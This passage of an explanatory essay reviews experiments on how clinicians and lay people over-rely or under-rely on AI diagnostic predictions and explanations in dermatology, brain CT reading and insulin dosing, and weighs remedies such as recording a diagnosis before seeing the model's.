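Xu and colleagues give an example of how the text misled people. The model classified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the explanation described one half as not matching the other. That was roughly true, and asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. The researchers found few invented signs in the explanations. More often, the signs described were only partly present or hard to see. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have made its tone more confident.

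Lay people's mistakes can also affect clinicians. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to find the right diagnosis and also talk them out of the wrong one.

### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 photographs and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each, most likely first. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, but the physicians didn't have to choose from a list. The model was right on about 79% of the photographs.

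Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise instead of following the model's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author adds that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, so a bad explanation "gets caught".

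But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. If physicians and lay people both abandoned half of their right answers when the model disagreed, the lay people's accuracy would fall from about 70% to 35%, and the physicians' from 11.5% to less than 6%. The physicians' loss is also harder to detect. Each of the 153 physicians saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, which gives about 380 answers in total. At 11.5% accuracy, only about 44 of those answers would have been right before the advice, or about 11 for each type of explanation.

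Accuracy also doesn't capture much of the over-reliance that may have occurred. If a physician first suspects eczema, the model suggests psoriasis and the true diagnosis is Lyme disease, she can adopt the model's answer without becoming less accurate. A better measure would be how often physicians switched to the model's wrong diagnosis. The respiratory failure study didn't have this problem because its clinicians started at 73% accuracy, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy considerably.

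The physicians' results contain clearer evidence of under-reliance. With AI, their first diagnosis was right for about 33% of the images, although the model was right for about 79%. They therefore put the right diagnosis first for at most about four in ten of the images that the model got right. One of their three diagnoses was right for about 60% of the images, so many of them probably added the model's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

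The written explanation helped the physicians least, raising the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 17.7 points, about eight points less than the prediction alone did. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). However, physicians who saw written explanations had a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could matter because a physician who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

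The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is better evidence that training protects people from the model's errors than the one between physicians and lay people, because those two groups did different tasks.

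Part of the analysis uses a questionable measure. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were never right on an image that the model got wrong, which partly counts lack of skill as deference. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two such images 78% of the time (0.885²), and would then count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the model and was right 70% of the time would miss both only 9% of the time. The researchers found that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with, and concluded that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but the finding is weakened because the measure would produce the same pattern among people who never looked at the advice.

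### Bleeding in the brain

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to decide whether head CT scans showed bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random, which avoids the practice effects present in many of the experiments on average accuracy.

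Rejecting correct advice harmed diagnosis more than following incorrect advice did, and participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, especially for difficult scans that showed bleeding. They didn't make reading faster.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of the trial, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. The trial included 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised participants, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For someone who is right 80% of the time alone, this raises the odds from 4 to 7.36, or an accuracy of 88%. The increase reflects both the annotations and the prediction, and applies only to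 cases in which the AI was right.

### How both findings can hold

The conflict between the dermatology and haemorrhage studies is smaller than it seems. If an AI is right in 40 of 50 cases, participants have 40 chances to under-rely on it and ten to over-rely, so under-reliance can cause more errors even if people find wrong advice quite persuasive. Lay people in the dermatology experiment also made better use of correct advice when the AI explained it, and on average they gained more than they lost.

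The studies differ more on the effect of explanations when the model is wrong. Written explanations clearly made wrong advice more harmful to lay people. In the haemorrhage trial, annotations reduced under-reliance, according to the abstract, which gives no matching result for over-reliance. Annotations may have increased over-reliance, but not enough to outweigh the gains.

There is also reason to expect annotations on a CT scan to do less harm than a paragraph about a mole. Fresh blood usually looks brighter than the surrounding brain, so a physician can often see whether there is blood at the marked spot. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be, and can't find out by looking at the photograph again. With the heatmap over the bones, the clinicians could see where it was bright, but not what the model had found there.

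Other evidence also suggests that under-reliance matters. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. AI advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points on average. By the researchers' measure, appropriate reliance was well below 50%, and under-reliance was more common and more damaging than over-reliance. The professionals always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

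The balance between the two kinds of error can also differ between patients in the same clinic. An explanation that makes nephrologists follow the kidney model more often may help most of their patients but harm those for whom the model is often wrong, such as muscular people with harmlessly high creatinine.

### Faulty explanations

When a model is wrong, its explanation is often misleading too, so it is hard to know whether the prediction or the explanation caused a clinician's mistake. Researchers can separate the two effects by attaching good and faulty explanations to both right and wrong predictions.

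Xu and colleagues ran a similar test using faults that occurred naturally. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for accuracy and for how much it could support a diagnosis, though they agreed with each other only moderately. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, lay people did about 12 points better with written explanations than with heatmaps, and nine points better than with similar images. Poor written explanations were apparently still persuasive, which helped people only because the model's prediction was right.

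Insulin dosing is a good task for testing how clinicians respond to deliberately introduced errors, because experts can set a reference dose for each patient. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients without AI, with an AI-recommended dose, and with both the recommended dose and an explanation. The researchers counted a clinician's choice as agreeing with an expert panel's if both changed the dose in the same direction and the two doses differed by no more than 20%.

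With such a reference, researchers can pair a correct recommendation with a wrong explanation. Suppose the panel and the model both recommend raising a patient's insulin dose from 16 units to 20, but the researchers change the explanation to give low blood sugar as the reason. Low blood sugar is a reason to give less insulin, so a clinician who reads the explanation carefully should object to it and check the patient's record. If clinicians choose 20 units just as often with the wrong explanation as with the true one, the explanation probably isn't affecting their decisions. If they reject the dose more often, they are using the explanation, but its error leads them to reject good advice. Explanations are therefore useful only if clinicians read them and the method that produces them rarely gets them wrong.

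The opposite test pairs a wrong dose with a convincing reason. This is closer to what critics of plausible explanations worry about, and the antidepressant experiment mentioned earlier provides some evidence of harm. Either test needs many more than eight clinicians to detect a moderate effect. Opinion surveys such as Wagner and Schlippe's can't show whether clinicians would notice a false explanation.

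### Deciding before seeing the prediction

One possible remedy for over-reliance is to have clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's. The neurologist would read the 82-year-old man's scan, record "normal for his age", and only then see the model's probability of 0.74. She would then need a reason to change her mind, instead of starting from the model's number and looking for reasons to agree with it.

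Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to one of two orders. Some answered alone and then again with the AI's advice. The others answered with the advice first and then again after the researchers had hidden it. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. The differences were half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, which could easily be chance, so the results don't justify the researchers' description of them as "clear evidence" for deciding before seeing the advice.

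The evidence for deciding before seeing the advice comes mainly from the number of deferential participants. Seeing the advice first raised their share by 8.4 points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations. But the physicians were split across eight combinations of explanation and order, with only about 19 in each, so 19 points is a difference of about four people. The measure also has the weakness described above.

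In the preprint's abstract, the researchers report that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. In the abstract of the published version, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they write more cautiously that seeing the advice first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

Deciding first can also anchor clinicians to their own mistakes. The primary care physicians' first diagnosis was wrong for nearly nine images out of ten, so most of these diagnoses needed to change. Where under-reliance is the larger problem, as in the haemorrhage trial, making clinicians defend their first answer could worsen it. Doing so also takes more of their time.

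A hospital might have neurologists record a diagnosis both before and after they see the model's prediction. If the hospital later learns the correct diagnosis, it can count how often the model corrected them and how often it misled them. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether a neurologist relied too much on the model or would have made the same mistake anyway.

The researchers also suggest using the first answer to decide what to show next, which seems more promising than a fixed order. When the neurologist and the model agree, a short explanation may be enough. When they disagree, the software could show similar cases or the findings that count against the model's prediction. Zewe describes a related suggestion that the AI should offer other conditions to consider after the clinician has given her own hypothesis. A hospital could also ask a second clinician to review any case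 in which the model has changed the first one's mind. None of these designs was part of the experiment, so they still need to be tested.

### Evidence that a clinician can check

Clinicians can check the facts in a written rationale even if the rationale isn't faithful to the model. Software could show only facts that clinicians can check, without explaining how the model reached its prediction. For the prospective kidney donor, it could show that nobody has repeated his tests, and for the 82-year-old man, it could show the volume of each hippocampus beside the normal range for his age.

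In the respiratory failure study, however, the clinicians could see the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray, which gave them much of what they needed. The biased predictions still lowered their accuracy. Showing evidence somewhere on the screen is therefore not enough. Placing it next to the prediction it contradicts might work better, but none of these experiments directly compared such a design with a heatmap or a written rationale.

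Clinicians also need to know how a model performs across groups of patients, which no single patient's record can show. If the biased pneumonia model had come with a table showing that it gave high scores to most patients over 80 with healthy lungs, a clinician could have discounted its predictions for that group without interpreting a heatmap. However, developers can produce such a table only for groups they have thought to test.

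Checking takes time here too. In the haemorrhage trial, Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations shortened reading by an average of 1.8 seconds compared with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that buys a model to save its radiologists time may be disappointed if they check the annotations properly. If they stop checking, it loses the protection against wrong advice that made the annotations useful.

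Annotations also make positive findings much easier to check than negative ones. If a model reports bleeding, it can mark the place for the radiologist to examine. If it misses a small bleed, the scan appears without marks, as a healthy patient's would, and the radiologist can check the prediction only by reading the whole scan as if there were no AI.
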